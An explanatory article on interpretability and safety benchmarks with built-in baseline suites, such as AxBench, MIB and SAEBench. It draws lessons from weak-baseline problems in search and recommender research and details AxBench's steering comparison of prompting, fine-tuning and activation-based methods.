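# Interpretability and safety benchmarks with built-in baseline suites

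## What a benchmark with built-in baselines is

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed dataset and a way of scoring that researchers share to compare methods. Some benchmarks in AI safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network) also include a baseline suite. This is a set of simpler or established methods whose code, settings or scores anyone can use. Researchers who propose a new method then compare it with these baselines by default.

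The suites address a weakness in how papers usually evaluate new methods. Researchers proposing a method pick the older methods to compare it with, run them, choose their settings and decide which results to print. Any of these steps can produce a weak baseline. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes two cases. One team tried to replicate seven papers that used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of language models, and saw no improvement, because the papers had reported scores for the untreated models well below those already on record. Another team examined 76 papers in which machine learning had supposedly beaten standard numerical methods for speed at solving partial differential equations, and found that 60 of them had understated how well the numerical methods perform.

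Most methods have hyperparameters, settings that a researcher fixes before training, and a single one can decide which method wins a comparison. In an experiment from *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), a standard image classifier had a test error of 3.8 per cent when trained with Nesterov momentum, an older algorithm, and 4.1 per cent with the newer AdamW. After a small change to the classifier's architecture, the error was 7.3 per cent with Nesterov and 4.2 per cent with AdamW. The routine remedy of raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training brought Nesterov's error back to 3.8 per cent. An author who favoured that newer algorithm and had not thought of this remedy would have reported a large win for AdamW in good faith.

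According to *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), researchers often tune their favoured algorithm for the best possible result but neglect the baselines, and later papers may then copy the whole experimental design, including the weak baselines. Interpretability had similar problems. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside a model, complained of "ad hoc evaluations". Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, found no benchmark that directly compared the rival proposals for controlling a language model's output. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards, asks authors to explain how they trained and optimised their baselines. This disclosure helps readers, but authors still choose which baselines to use, a choice that a shared suite partly removes.

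### What the suites compare

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector for that token, called the activation, which is often a few thousand numbers long. In the sentence "It rained all night", the token "rained" has one activation at the tenth layer and a different one at the twentieth.

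A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property from activations. Suppose a researcher has a thousand hotel reviews, half of them favourable. She runs the model on each review, saves the activation x at the last token, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b is positive for the favourable reviews and negative for the rest. If the rule also works on new reviews, the activations contain information about whether a review is favourable, though the model might not use it. With difference-in-means (DiffMean), she doesn't fit w but computes it by subtracting the average activation on the unfavourable reviews from the average on the favourable ones.

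Both techniques need labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It is a wide one-layer network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features or latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, give the basic version. An encoder computes h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training minimises

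‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises large or numerous latents, and λ sets the balance. One latent might respond almost only to text about baseball, although nobody labelled any text that way.

Steering means changing a model's output towards a chosen concept or behaviour. For example, a user can make a model bring up the sea in its answers by writing an instruction into the prompt. A researcher can also edit activations while the model writes, replacing an activation x with x + αv, where v is a direction that represents the sea and α sets the strength. The direction may come from a probe, an SAE or DiffMean. A researcher can also fine-tune the model by training it further on answers that mention the sea. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and trains only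 a low-rank addition BA, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-8 addition has 65,536 numbers to train, compared with about 16.8 million in W.

Somebody then has to decide whether the answers mention the sea and still make sense. When there are thousands of answers, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs according to written criteria. For example, an answer might score 0 if it doesn't mention the sea, 1 if it mentions it in passing and 2 if it dwells on it.

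Work on circuits instead tries to find where in the model a computation happens. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that a researcher thinks carries out a task. Mueller and colleagues use the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". A researcher might propose that a handful of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) do this. To check, she uses activation patching, which means she leaves those heads and their connections alone and overwrites the rest of the model's activations with values from an altered sentence, in which a third person gives the apple. If the model still favours "Mary" as strongly as before, the proposed circuit was enough to produce that preference.

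Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows specified knowledge, ideally without harming its other abilities. For example, a developer might want a model to fail questions about dangerous biology but still pass ones about history. A model that fails the biology questions may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped showing it. To help tell which, a tester can use a relearning attack, which means briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model to see whether the answers come back.

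### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that represents some task or ability and that a research community uses to compare methods. The practice goes back to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, where Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the American defence research agency, promoted a common framework for quantitative tests. This definition doesn't specify which methods to compare against, so two researchers can use the same data and metric but choose different baselines. A baseline suite gives them a shared set.

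Researchers fit their methods on a benchmark's training set, choose settings on its validation set and compute the final score on its test set. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025), a scheme for describing benchmarks uniformly, requires that these sets not overlap and that nobody enlarge or clean the data afterwards unless the rules allow it, so that the benchmark stays the same.

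A metric turns a method's output into a number. A common metric for detectors is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Changing the metric makes a different benchmark even if the data stay the same, because the most accurate method may not be the fastest.

Baseline suites vary in how demanding they are. In *DataPerf* (2022), a set of contests about improving training data, each contest came with a baseline implementation that set a minimum standard and discouraged random entries. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a range of baselines, from a rule of thumb, which shows whether learning helps at all, to a set of strong current algorithms, which shows whether the new idea adds anything. The most useful interpretability and safety suites are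 closer to the textbook's approach, because they include whatever a practitioner would otherwise have used.

Tuning rules set how much effort can go into tuning the proposed method and each baseline, and on which data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts a baseline as strong only if it received at least as much care and compute as the proposed method, and says researchers should state the budget, such as 30 validation runs for every algorithm followed by fixed settings on held-out cases. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* also treats the tuning procedure as part of the method's definition, because the same algorithm can give substantially different results when tuned over a different range of settings. On this view, the description of a LoRA baseline has to include the ranks and learning rates that were tried.

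The last part is the leaderboard, a public table of results, and the process for adding new entries to it. That process determines who runs what, and how far anyone can trust the comparison depends largely on that.

### Three strengths of built-in comparison

In the weakest arrangement, the benchmark supplies published scores and researchers copy them. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, part of AxBench, lists scores for a dozen methods, and a researcher with a new method adds a row by proposing a change to the project's files. Because any reader can look up the published scores, it is hard to omit an inconvenient rival method, or report a poor result from running it badly, without being noticed. A published score that researchers reuse without rerunning or retuning the method is called a frozen baseline. Comparisons with frozen baselines can be unfair because the new method may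 have been run under different conditions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* points out that small differences in set-up can raise or lower a score regardless of the method, and that a proper comparison usually means reproducing the old result in the same code, which is very laborious. Frozen baselines also become outdated, since new methods can use techniques discovered after the baselines were run. Maintainers can counter this by running a living benchmark, whose tasks, baselines or metrics they update after publication.

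Runnable code removes much of the work of comparing a new method with existing ones. Stanford NLP's *AxBench* code includes more than ten interpretability methods along with prompting and fine-tuning, ready-made data, and commands for testing a new method. Karvonen and colleagues supply more than 200 trained SAEs and a single script that runs all their evaluations. They advise anyone with a new SAE design to train it at several levels of sparsity alongside "directly comparable baselines". Researchers who follow such instructions can compare old and new methods under the same set-up, on their own model if they like.

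She still runs everything herself, however. She can tune her own method for weeks and leave the baselines at their default settings, which may be poor for a new model, as Nesterov's were after the change of architecture. She can choose to report the layers and metrics that favour her method. If the test data are public, she can also check her score against them as often as she wants.

In the strictest arrangement, the organisers score entries on data that nobody else has. According to *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, statistical theory always called for keeping test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for each task alongside the public one. Entrants upload a circuit, or a learned transformation of activations and where to apply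 it, for the organisers to evaluate. For the task about Mary and John, the private sentences contain names and objects that are not in the public ones. A 2025 competition used the benchmark, and its leaderboard remains open to new entries, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

Hidden data prevent direct tuning on the test set, and central scoring prevents authors from misreporting their own results. Effort can still be unequal. An organiser who scores an uploaded circuit does not repeat the search that produced it, so the entrant may have spent a month on settings while the organisers spent a day on each baseline. Repeated entries also leak information, because someone who submits fifty variants and keeps the one with the best private score has in effect tuned on the private set without reading it. Secrecy does not help if the tasks are the wrong ones, and Mueller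 and colleagues themselves call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important".

### Baselines and controls

In interpretability, it is useful to distinguish baselines from controls, though writers on method often use the terms interchangeably; *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, calls a baseline "an experimental control". A baseline is a method that someone with the same goal might use instead. Prompting is a baseline for steering because it can achieve the same goal. A control is a comparison that contains no real signal by construction, and it shows what score chance or an artefact of the measurement can produce.

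The random circuits in MIB are controls and are not meant to explain the model. Mueller and colleagues give every connection in the model a random importance score between −1 and 1, build circuits from the highest-scoring connections, and evaluate them in the same way as the circuits that real methods find.

Comparing a method with a baseline supports different conclusions from comparing it with a control. If a prompt steers a model better than an SAE does, the prompt is the better tool for steering, but the SAE may still have found something true about the model. If the SAE's features score no higher than random directions, the score is no evidence that it found anything, though either the method or the metric may be at fault. A method that beats its control has picked up some signal, but a user with a practical task has no reason to prefer it until it also beats the baselines.

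### What a suite might change

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes machine learning as a field in which a new algorithm is justified largely by outperforming the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. If authors and reviewers in interpretability and safety follow that rule, including strong, simple methods in a suite should affect which methods get published. Some papers' methods would fail to beat a prompt or a linear probe, and some simple methods would get attention they had lacked. But authors can also use a different test, or argue that their method serves a purpose the suite does not measure. Whether the suites have changed what gets published is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because a field's interests shift for many other reasons in the same years.

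Researchers can also overfit to a fixed suite by coming to prefer methods that suit its particular tasks, models and baselines but do no better elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues warn that work on the same tasks can turn into hill-climbing on a narrow range of inputs, and they chose two of their four tasks because interpretability researchers had not studied them much. Built-in baselines add a risk that a dataset alone doesn't have, because an author can learn to beat the listed version of fine-tuning, at its listed settings, without having a method that beats fine-tuning done well.

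## What information retrieval and recommender research learned about weak baselines

Researchers in two older fields, information retrieval (the study of search engines) and recommender systems (which suggest films, books or products), have already checked whether shared data and public scores lead to fair comparisons. In both fields, they reviewed years of papers and found that many of the claimed gains came from weak baselines, although strong ones were freely available.

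The standard problem in information retrieval is ad hoc retrieval, or ranking a fixed set of documents for a new query. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which supplies test collections for this problem. Each collection contains documents, queries (called topics) and relevance judgments, which record the documents that human assessors found relevant to each topic. Teams submit ranked lists, called runs, and the organisers score them.

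The usual metric in this literature is average precision (AP). Each relevant document in a ranked list gets a precision, which is the share of documents up to and including that one that are relevant. AP is the average of these precisions over all the relevant documents. If a topic has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, so the AP is 0.75. A system's score is its mean AP over all topics.

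### A decade of claimed gains

*Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009) tabulated the scores in 108 papers published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Most of the papers aimed to make search more accurate, and a great many claimed significant improvements. On the ad hoc collections, however, scores showed no upward trend. Even in 2008, many new results on old collections were below the median run from a decade earlier. Apart from scores in three papers, no ad hoc result beat the best automatic run from the original TREC evaluation. Terrier, a publicly available search engine, scored 0.248 on one collection, higher than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. The team's better-known paper, *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, made the same argument to a wider audience later that year.

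The evidence that baselines were weak is stronger than the evidence that search had stopped improving, though later writers sometimes cited this work as proof of the latter. In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (2016), Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues pointed out that the plots mixed short queries with long ones, and that the best TREC runs had usually used the long ones. When they compared only short-query results, they found that published methods had beaten the best TREC score more than once, and that on two collections most of them had. Armstrong and colleagues had also found steady gains on one web search task.

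### Gains that do not add up

A field can report steady gains without making progress. Suppose the best run in the original evaluation of a collection scored 0.33, and four papers on the same collection appear over the next eight years.

| Paper | Baseline | New method | Claimed gain | Best known score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.25 | 13.6% | 0.33 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.27 | 12.5% | 0.33 |
| C | 0.23 | 0.26 | 13.0% | 0.33 |
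| D | 0.25 | 0.28 | 12.0% | 0.33 |

The best known score hasn't moved, even though all four comparisons may be honest and statistically significant. The gains sum to 0.12, so if they added up when combined, applying all four methods to a system that scores 0.22 would raise its score to 0.34, a new record, but nobody has built that system.

Building it might not help either. Suppose each method is a different way of finding documents that contain "automobile" when the query contains "car". Adding any one of them to a bare keyword search raises the score by 0.03. Adding a second gains almost nothing, because it mostly finds the same documents. The system that scored 0.33 probably handled synonyms from the start. Retrieval researchers call a gain additive if it remains when they add the method to an already good system.

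Kharazmi and colleagues tested search result diversification on weak, medium and strong baselines. Diversification reorders results to cover several meanings of a query, such as the animal and the car for "jaguar". They applied nine versions of it to 71 runs from TREC's web search evaluations. One version, which used TREC's own list of meanings for each query, significantly improved 18 of the 19 weak runs, 25 of the 42 medium ones and one of the 10 strong ones. The versions without such a list significantly improved none of the strong runs and often made them significantly worse. The strong runs still had room for improvement, because an ideal reordering of the same documents scored 24 per cent higher on average than the diversified runs. None of the seven papers they checked that had proposed diversification methods had used a baseline from the strong group.

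### Neural rankers against a tuned keyword search

In the 2010s many retrieval researchers turned to neural networks. The obvious older rival was BM25, a formula that scores a document D by the query words in it:

score(D) = Σ IDF(q) · f(q, D) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / L)]

The sum runs over the query words q. f(q, D) is the number of times q occurs in D, IDF(q) is larger for rare words, |D| is the document's length and L is the average document length. The constant k₁ controls how much further repetitions of a word add to the score, and b controls how much the score is reduced for long documents. An extension called RM3 runs the query once, adds characteristic words from the top few documents to the query, and searches again.

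Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, carefully tuned BM25 and RM3 on Robust04, a TREC collection of news articles. He tried 40 values of BM25's k₁ with 19 values of b, and also searched over RM3's settings. He compared the results with two new neural papers, which he left unnamed, using their division of topics into training and test sets. In the first paper, the best model had an AP of 0.2971 and the RM3 baseline 0.2865, while Lin's RM3 scored 0.2973. That paper's basic keyword search was well tuned, but its RM3 was built on a slightly weaker formula than BM25. In the second paper, the best model scored 0.272 and was compared only with two versions of BM25, which scored 0.238 and 0.250. Lin's RM3 scored 0.2991.

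Two papers are only anecdotal evidence, as Lin acknowledged, and the second had used Robust04 only for context. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019), which Lin co-wrote, therefore surveyed 109 papers from 2005 to 2018 that reported AP scores on Robust04. In 36 papers, the baseline scored below 0.258, the median TREC run from 2004. In 65, even the best result was below RM3 at its default settings. Only six papers beat the best TREC run, which scored 0.333, and the highest score, 0.3686, dated from 2009.

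They also tested whether the gains from neural models add to those from a tuned RM3. Each of five neural models rescored the documents that RM3 had retrieved, and the final score was a weighted average of the neural and RM3 scores. Only DRMM gave a significant improvement. It raised AP from 0.3033 to 0.3152, about half the gain its original paper had reported over plain BM25 (0.255 to 0.279). The other four models changed AP by less than 0.004. The experiment covered one toolkit's versions of these models and used little training data, so it does not rule out that they would do better with a commercial search engine's click records. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey, reports that another team later got the same result with more models and different code.

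A year after his first article, Lin wrote *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), in which he recanted and cited the field's rapid progress. More recent scores support his revised view. On BEIR, a benchmark that combines many retrieval datasets, a neural model called SPLADE-v3 clearly beats BM25, according to *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026). The retests had correctly shown that most of the earlier neural models added little on the collection they used, but those results were a poor predictor of how neural models would perform a few years later.

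### Simple recommenders against neural ones

In recommender research, even reproducing the new methods was difficult. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, found 18 papers from four leading conferences that proposed neural networks for recommending a short list of items. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, using the original authors' code and data.

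They ran the seven methods at the best settings their authors had reported and compared them with simple methods, trying 35 settings for each. One simple method, ItemKNN, recommends items whose users overlap with those of items the user already likes. It measures the similarity of items i and j as

s(i, j) = (r_i · r_j) / (‖r_i‖ ‖r_j‖ + h)

where r_i lists which users chose item i, and h lowers the similarity of items that few users have in common. The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones. On one dataset, recommending the same most popular items to everybody put a suitable item in the top five 54 per cent of the time, against 42 per cent for the neural method. The seventh neural method beat all the simple ones but did not consistently beat SLIM, a linear method from 2011. An extended study, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility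 and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, raised the count to 26 papers, of which 12 were reproducible, and older methods could outperform 11 of those.

The original papers contained several kinds of error. Two teams used test results to decide when to stop training. Another team shared a test set that contained far more popular items than a random split would produce. Their method beat the best simple baseline by 50 per cent on that split, but did worse than nearly every other method on properly random splits.

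Researchers also reuse weak baselines from earlier papers. Several later papers used a neural method called NCF as a state-of-the-art baseline, although ItemKNN beat it on one of its two original datasets and SLIM beat it on the other. A new method can therefore improve on NCF and still be worse than methods that predate neural recommenders.

### When an old method overtakes its successors

Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, found a similar problem on MovieLens 10M, a benchmark where everyone used the same data and metric. The task was to predict the star ratings that users gave to films. The metric was root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical size of a prediction's error in stars. Their baseline was matrix factorization, which gives each user and each film a vector and predicts a rating from the product of the two vectors.

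Earlier papers had reported an error of 0.8197 for a Bayesian version of matrix factorization, one of the worst scores on the benchmark. Rendle and colleagues reran it and got 0.7633, about the same as the best method proposed for the benchmark in the previous five years (0.7634). They then lowered the error to 0.7523 by adding the date of each rating and which films each user had watched, using techniques that were about ten years old.

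The earlier papers had searched over hyperparameters, shared code and reported small standard deviations. One reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for this baseline, although the commonly cited figure was more than 0.05 too high. A standard deviation measures how much results vary between runs of one set-up, so it can be small even when the set-up is bad.

They contrasted this with the Netflix Prize, a contest to reduce the RMSE of Netflix's own recommender by 10 per cent. Teams also had trouble with plain matrix factorization at first. Early entrants got errors of about 0.93, and later ones got below 0.90 with essentially the same model. The later scores come from a slightly easier test set, but that explains only about 0.007 of the difference. Any reduction in error moved entrants up the leaderboard, so they had a reason to keep tuning a familiar method. An academic who did the same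 on MovieLens would have had trouble publishing the result.

Rendle and colleagues therefore advise researchers against rerunning many baselines, and recommend standard benchmarks whose baseline scores the whole community has tuned. This is an argument for frozen baselines, which can be unfair when conditions differ. Whether to reuse a published score or rerun the baseline depends on how much work went into the published score. After three years of competition, a Netflix Prize score for matrix factorization was probably better than anything a newcomer would get in a week. The MovieLens scores were also public, but they came from poorly tuned baselines, and each new paper that copied them repeated the error.

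### How the remedies fared

TREC gave the field strong reference scores, because many teams competed on each collection and the organisers published the results. But authors could ignore these scores, and a third of the Robust04 papers used baselines below the median run. TREC also issues new topics every year, and scores on different topics are not comparable, so no single table shows the field's progress.

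To make earlier results harder to ignore, Armstrong and colleagues built EvaluatIR, a website where researchers could upload runs and compare them with a large database of previous ones. They acknowledged that few new methods could compete with established systems, so authors who used the site risked immediate rejection. Lin reports that the site "never gained traction" and that several similar efforts also failed. He saw a collective action problem, in which if only one researcher adopts stronger baselines, that researcher publishes less for the same work. He suggested that conference chairs ban weak baselines and that a new leaderboard run submitted code on hidden data.

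Reproducible toolkits took less work for authors to use and have done better. Anserini, an open-source toolkit Lin worked on, produces standard keyword baselines such as BM25 from a few commands. The BM25 runs in *The Fusion Tax* (2026) matched Anserini's published scores to four decimals on seven datasets. A common Python version of BM25 scored between 0.01 and 0.20 lower on nDCG@10, a metric that rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. On a collection of papers about COVID-19, it scored 0.459, against 0.656 for Anserini. An author who used the Python version as a baseline could report a large gain from a method whose only real change was the search library.

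New benchmarks still need this kind of check. When researchers added baselines for BRIGHT, a recent retrieval benchmark, to Anserini, their first BM25 scores differed from those in the original BRIGHT paper (*Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, 2025). *Dhara Bench* (2026), a benchmark about Indian knowledge systems, includes a saved BM25 run, its exact settings (k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4) and a script to rescore it. Anyone can reproduce this baseline, but its developers did not tune it, so a method that beats it might not beat a tuned BM25 or RM3.

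BM25, the keyword-search baseline on BEIR, has remained informative because it shows which neural retrievers improve on keyword search. In *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, BM25 has an average nDCG@10 of 0.427, compared with 0.251 for DPR, an influential neural retriever, and 0.508 for SPLADE-v3, another neural retriever. The same evaluation reproduced 76 of 109 published results with only small deviations. Its other 188 results had no published counterpart, so authors had often skipped datasets on which others might have wanted to compare methods.

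Recommender researchers have libraries such as RecBole, Elliot and Cornac, which put many methods and metrics in one framework. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) reviewed 50 papers from a conference's reproducibility track and found that these three libraries were the most common. The papers contained 186 algorithms, but only six appeared ten or more times, and 29 papers did not report how they split the data. Some papers used the libraries' default settings or did not describe their tuning. A library can ensure that two methods are tested on the same data with the same metric, but researchers still have to tune both methods.

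The freedom to choose baselines is also a problem. *RecBaselines2023* (2023) lists 363 different baselines in 903 recommender papers, with about six per paper. With so many options, an author can usually find six that the proposed method outperforms.

### Weak baselines in 2025 and 2026

Weak baselines persist despite these tools. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) examined 13 recent papers on recommenders that try to infer what a user wants at the moment. They got the code for five to run, almost the same share as in 2019. Each of the five lost to at least one properly tuned traditional method.

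Two of their cases show how an apparently careful comparison goes wrong. One paper took its "optimal" settings for three baselines from an earlier paper by the same researchers, which had fixed the length of the vectors without tuning it. Another gave every method vectors of length 64 "for a fair comparison", which can handicap a baseline that needs longer vectors. The second paper's music data also had a leak between training and test sets that affected 17,290 of 23,566 users.

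The pattern extends to newer kinds of model. *Eval4DiRec* (2026) describes Benigni and colleagues' study of recommenders based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. The team could fully reproduce only a minority of the results, and well-tuned simpler methods often did better than the diffusion models.

Some researchers now tune the baselines in their own papers. In *Keeping the Index Open* (2026), a new recommender found 37.4 per cent of the relevant items in its top 20. An older method, SASRec, found about 35 per cent when retrained at its published settings, so the new method would have won. After five rounds of tuning, SASRec found 38.9 per cent, and the paper reports that the new method lost. Its authors could accept this because they were offering a different advantage, the ability to handle new items. Tuning changed the scores of four of the six baselines by between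 0.9 and 4 percentage points, which is more than the whole improvement claimed in many papers.

### What carries over to interpretability and safety

In interpretability, as in search, a method's name is not enough to specify a baseline. "BM25" can score 0.459 or 0.656 on the same documents, and "fine-tuning" or "a linear probe" leaves at least as much open. Researchers have already retuned the LoRA baseline on AxBench. A suite therefore needs to fix the code and settings behind each name and include methods from outside the currently popular family. Papers that compare new SAEs only with older SAEs could repeat what happened with NCF, where each method improved on the previous one without being compared with a simple alternative.

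The incentives are similar too. An interpretability researcher who spends a month improving the prompting baseline makes her own method look worse and has little to publish. The Netflix Prize suggests that benchmarks could avoid this problem by letting people enter improved versions of old methods and giving them credit for it.

Other strengths of retrieval benchmarks are harder to copy. TREC's assessors finished judging the relevance of Robust04 articles by 2004, and those judgments still apply. A saved run therefore gets the same score whenever someone evaluates it, and Yang and colleagues could put fourteen years of papers on one scale. A steered language model writes new text that no assessor has seen, so a benchmark often relies on an LLM judge. If the maintainers replace the judge, they have to rescore every baseline, which they can do only if they kept the outputs.

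Retrieval methods also search the same documents whatever model they use, while a probe or an SAE is trained on one layer of one model. When researchers move to a newer language model, they have to retrain most of the baselines, and the tuning may not transfer. If they change models every year, they can't spend three years calibrating a score on the same one.

Finally, retrieval researchers dispute metrics but mostly agree that the task is to rank relevant documents above irrelevant ones. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether a method should control a model, predict its behaviour or explain its computations, so losing to a simple baseline at one of these may not show that a method fails at the others. Safety benchmarks that include an attacker have a further problem, because a badly tuned relearning attack makes an unlearning method look good, much as a badly tuned BM25 made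 neural rankers look good. No fixed set of attacks can include every one that someone might try.

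## Steering benchmarks that include prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting is an obvious alternative to steering a model by editing its activations, since anyone can do it without access to the model's internals. AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford NLP released in January 2025, compares prompting, fine-tuning and a range of activation-based methods on the same concepts and with the same judge. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did badly; in the words of the paper's subtitle, "even simple baselines outperform" them. Two groups have since argued that SAEs can do much better than they did in AxBench.

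### Concepts and examples

The concepts come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote short labels for the latents after reading texts that activate them. Stanford NLP sampled 500 of these labels at each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Both models are the instruction-tuned versions.

Two tasks use the labels. In concept detection, a method scores how strongly a concept is present in a text. In steering, it has to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated request.

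Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the positive examples by working the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. The negative examples are the Gemma model's answers to other instructions, reused for every concept to save money. The test set for detection also contains hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a word related to the concept in a different sense. For baseball, a hard negative might be a text about cave-dwelling bats. Each generated example cost less than $0.00006, so a concept's training set cost under a cent.

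### The built-in methods

DiffMean is the simplest of the methods that use these examples. If H⁺ is the set of token activations from the positive texts and H⁻ the set from the negative ones, its direction is

w = (1/|H⁺|) Σ h⁺ − (1/|H⁻|) Σ h⁻

scaled to length 1. To detect a concept, DiffMean computes h · w for every token and takes the highest value as the text's score. To steer, it adds αw to each activation. Most of the other activation-based methods work in the same way and differ only in how they find w.

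| Method | What it does | What it could use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to include the concept, which goes before the user's request | The concept's description |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights | Positive examples |
| LoRA | Trains a low-rank addition to the weights | Positive examples |
| LoReFT | Trains a low-rank edit to the activations | Positive examples |
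| Supervised steering vector | Trains a vector that makes the positive answers more probable when added to the activations | Positive examples |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one vector for detection and steering together | Labelled examples |
| DiffMean | Subtracts one average activation from another | Positive and negative examples |
| Linear probe | Fits a direction that separates the two classes | Positive and negative examples |
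| PCA | Finds the direction along which positive activations vary most | Positive examples |
| LAT | Finds the main direction among differences between random pairs of activations | All examples, without their labels |
| SAE | Uses the latent whose label is the concept | The trained SAE and its labels |
| SAE-A | Uses the latent that best separates the examples | The trained SAE and labelled examples |
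| Bag-of-words | Classifies a text by the words in it (detection only) | Positive and negative examples |

Prompting used the least information about each concept, with no examples and no access to weights or activations, but it benefited from Google's instruction tuning and GPT-4o-mini's understanding of the concept. The SAE also used no examples, though Google had already trained it on a large amount of text. For Gemma-2-2B, Stanford NLP used SAEs trained on the base model, before instruction tuning, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

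ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning) is Stanford NLP's own method. It gives each token a detection score of ReLU(h · w), where h is the token's activation and w is a learned direction. During training, the method averages the k highest scores in a text, multiplies w by that average and adds the result to every activation. It then adjusts w so that the model, with this addition, becomes more likely to write the positive answers. Texts in which the concept is strong are therefore steered more strongly, and w has to work as both a detector and a steering vector.

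### How the steering score works

To test steering, Stanford NLP took ten instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a set of general requests to chatbots, and had the steered model answer each one. GPT-4o-mini then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: how well it incorporates the concept (c), how closely it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). An answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

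score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and it is 0 if any rating is 0.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) includes rated answers that show how this scoring works. With a latent for alcohol turned up, the model correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then warned against excessive drinking. The answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0.

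A single answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Because every nonzero score is at least 1, the share of answers with a nonzero score can't be higher than the average score. The SAE baseline averages 0.165, so at least 83 per cent of its answers got a zero on one of the three ratings.

Methods that add a vector also need a strength, α. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model keeps repeating one word. Stanford NLP tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best one on five of the ten instructions and reported the score on the other five. With only five answers to judge each strength by, some of the choices were probably poor. Prompting avoided this source of error because it has no strength to set.

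### The steering results

| Method | 2B, mean of layers 10 and 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average of four sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.24 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.16 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

Prompting has the highest average, but its lead comes entirely from the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, it ties with LoReFT. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scores about 50% higher than it does on the smaller model, while LoReFT improves only slightly and LoRA gets a little worse. This may be because larger models usually follow instructions better, which would help prompting more than the methods that change weights or activations, but that is a guess based on only two models from one family.

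Stanford NLP concluded that fine-tuning came second and that ReFT-r1 was the only activation-based method to compete with it. That conclusion depends on counting LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it edits activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged. If LoReFT counts as activation-based, then an activation-based method came second overall and matched prompting on the smaller model. The clearer division in the table is between methods trained to make the model write the positive answers (LoReFT, LoRA and ReFT-r1) and methods that take a direction from activation statistics or from an SAE. The supervised steering vector is an exception, since it has the same training objective as the first group but did much worse.

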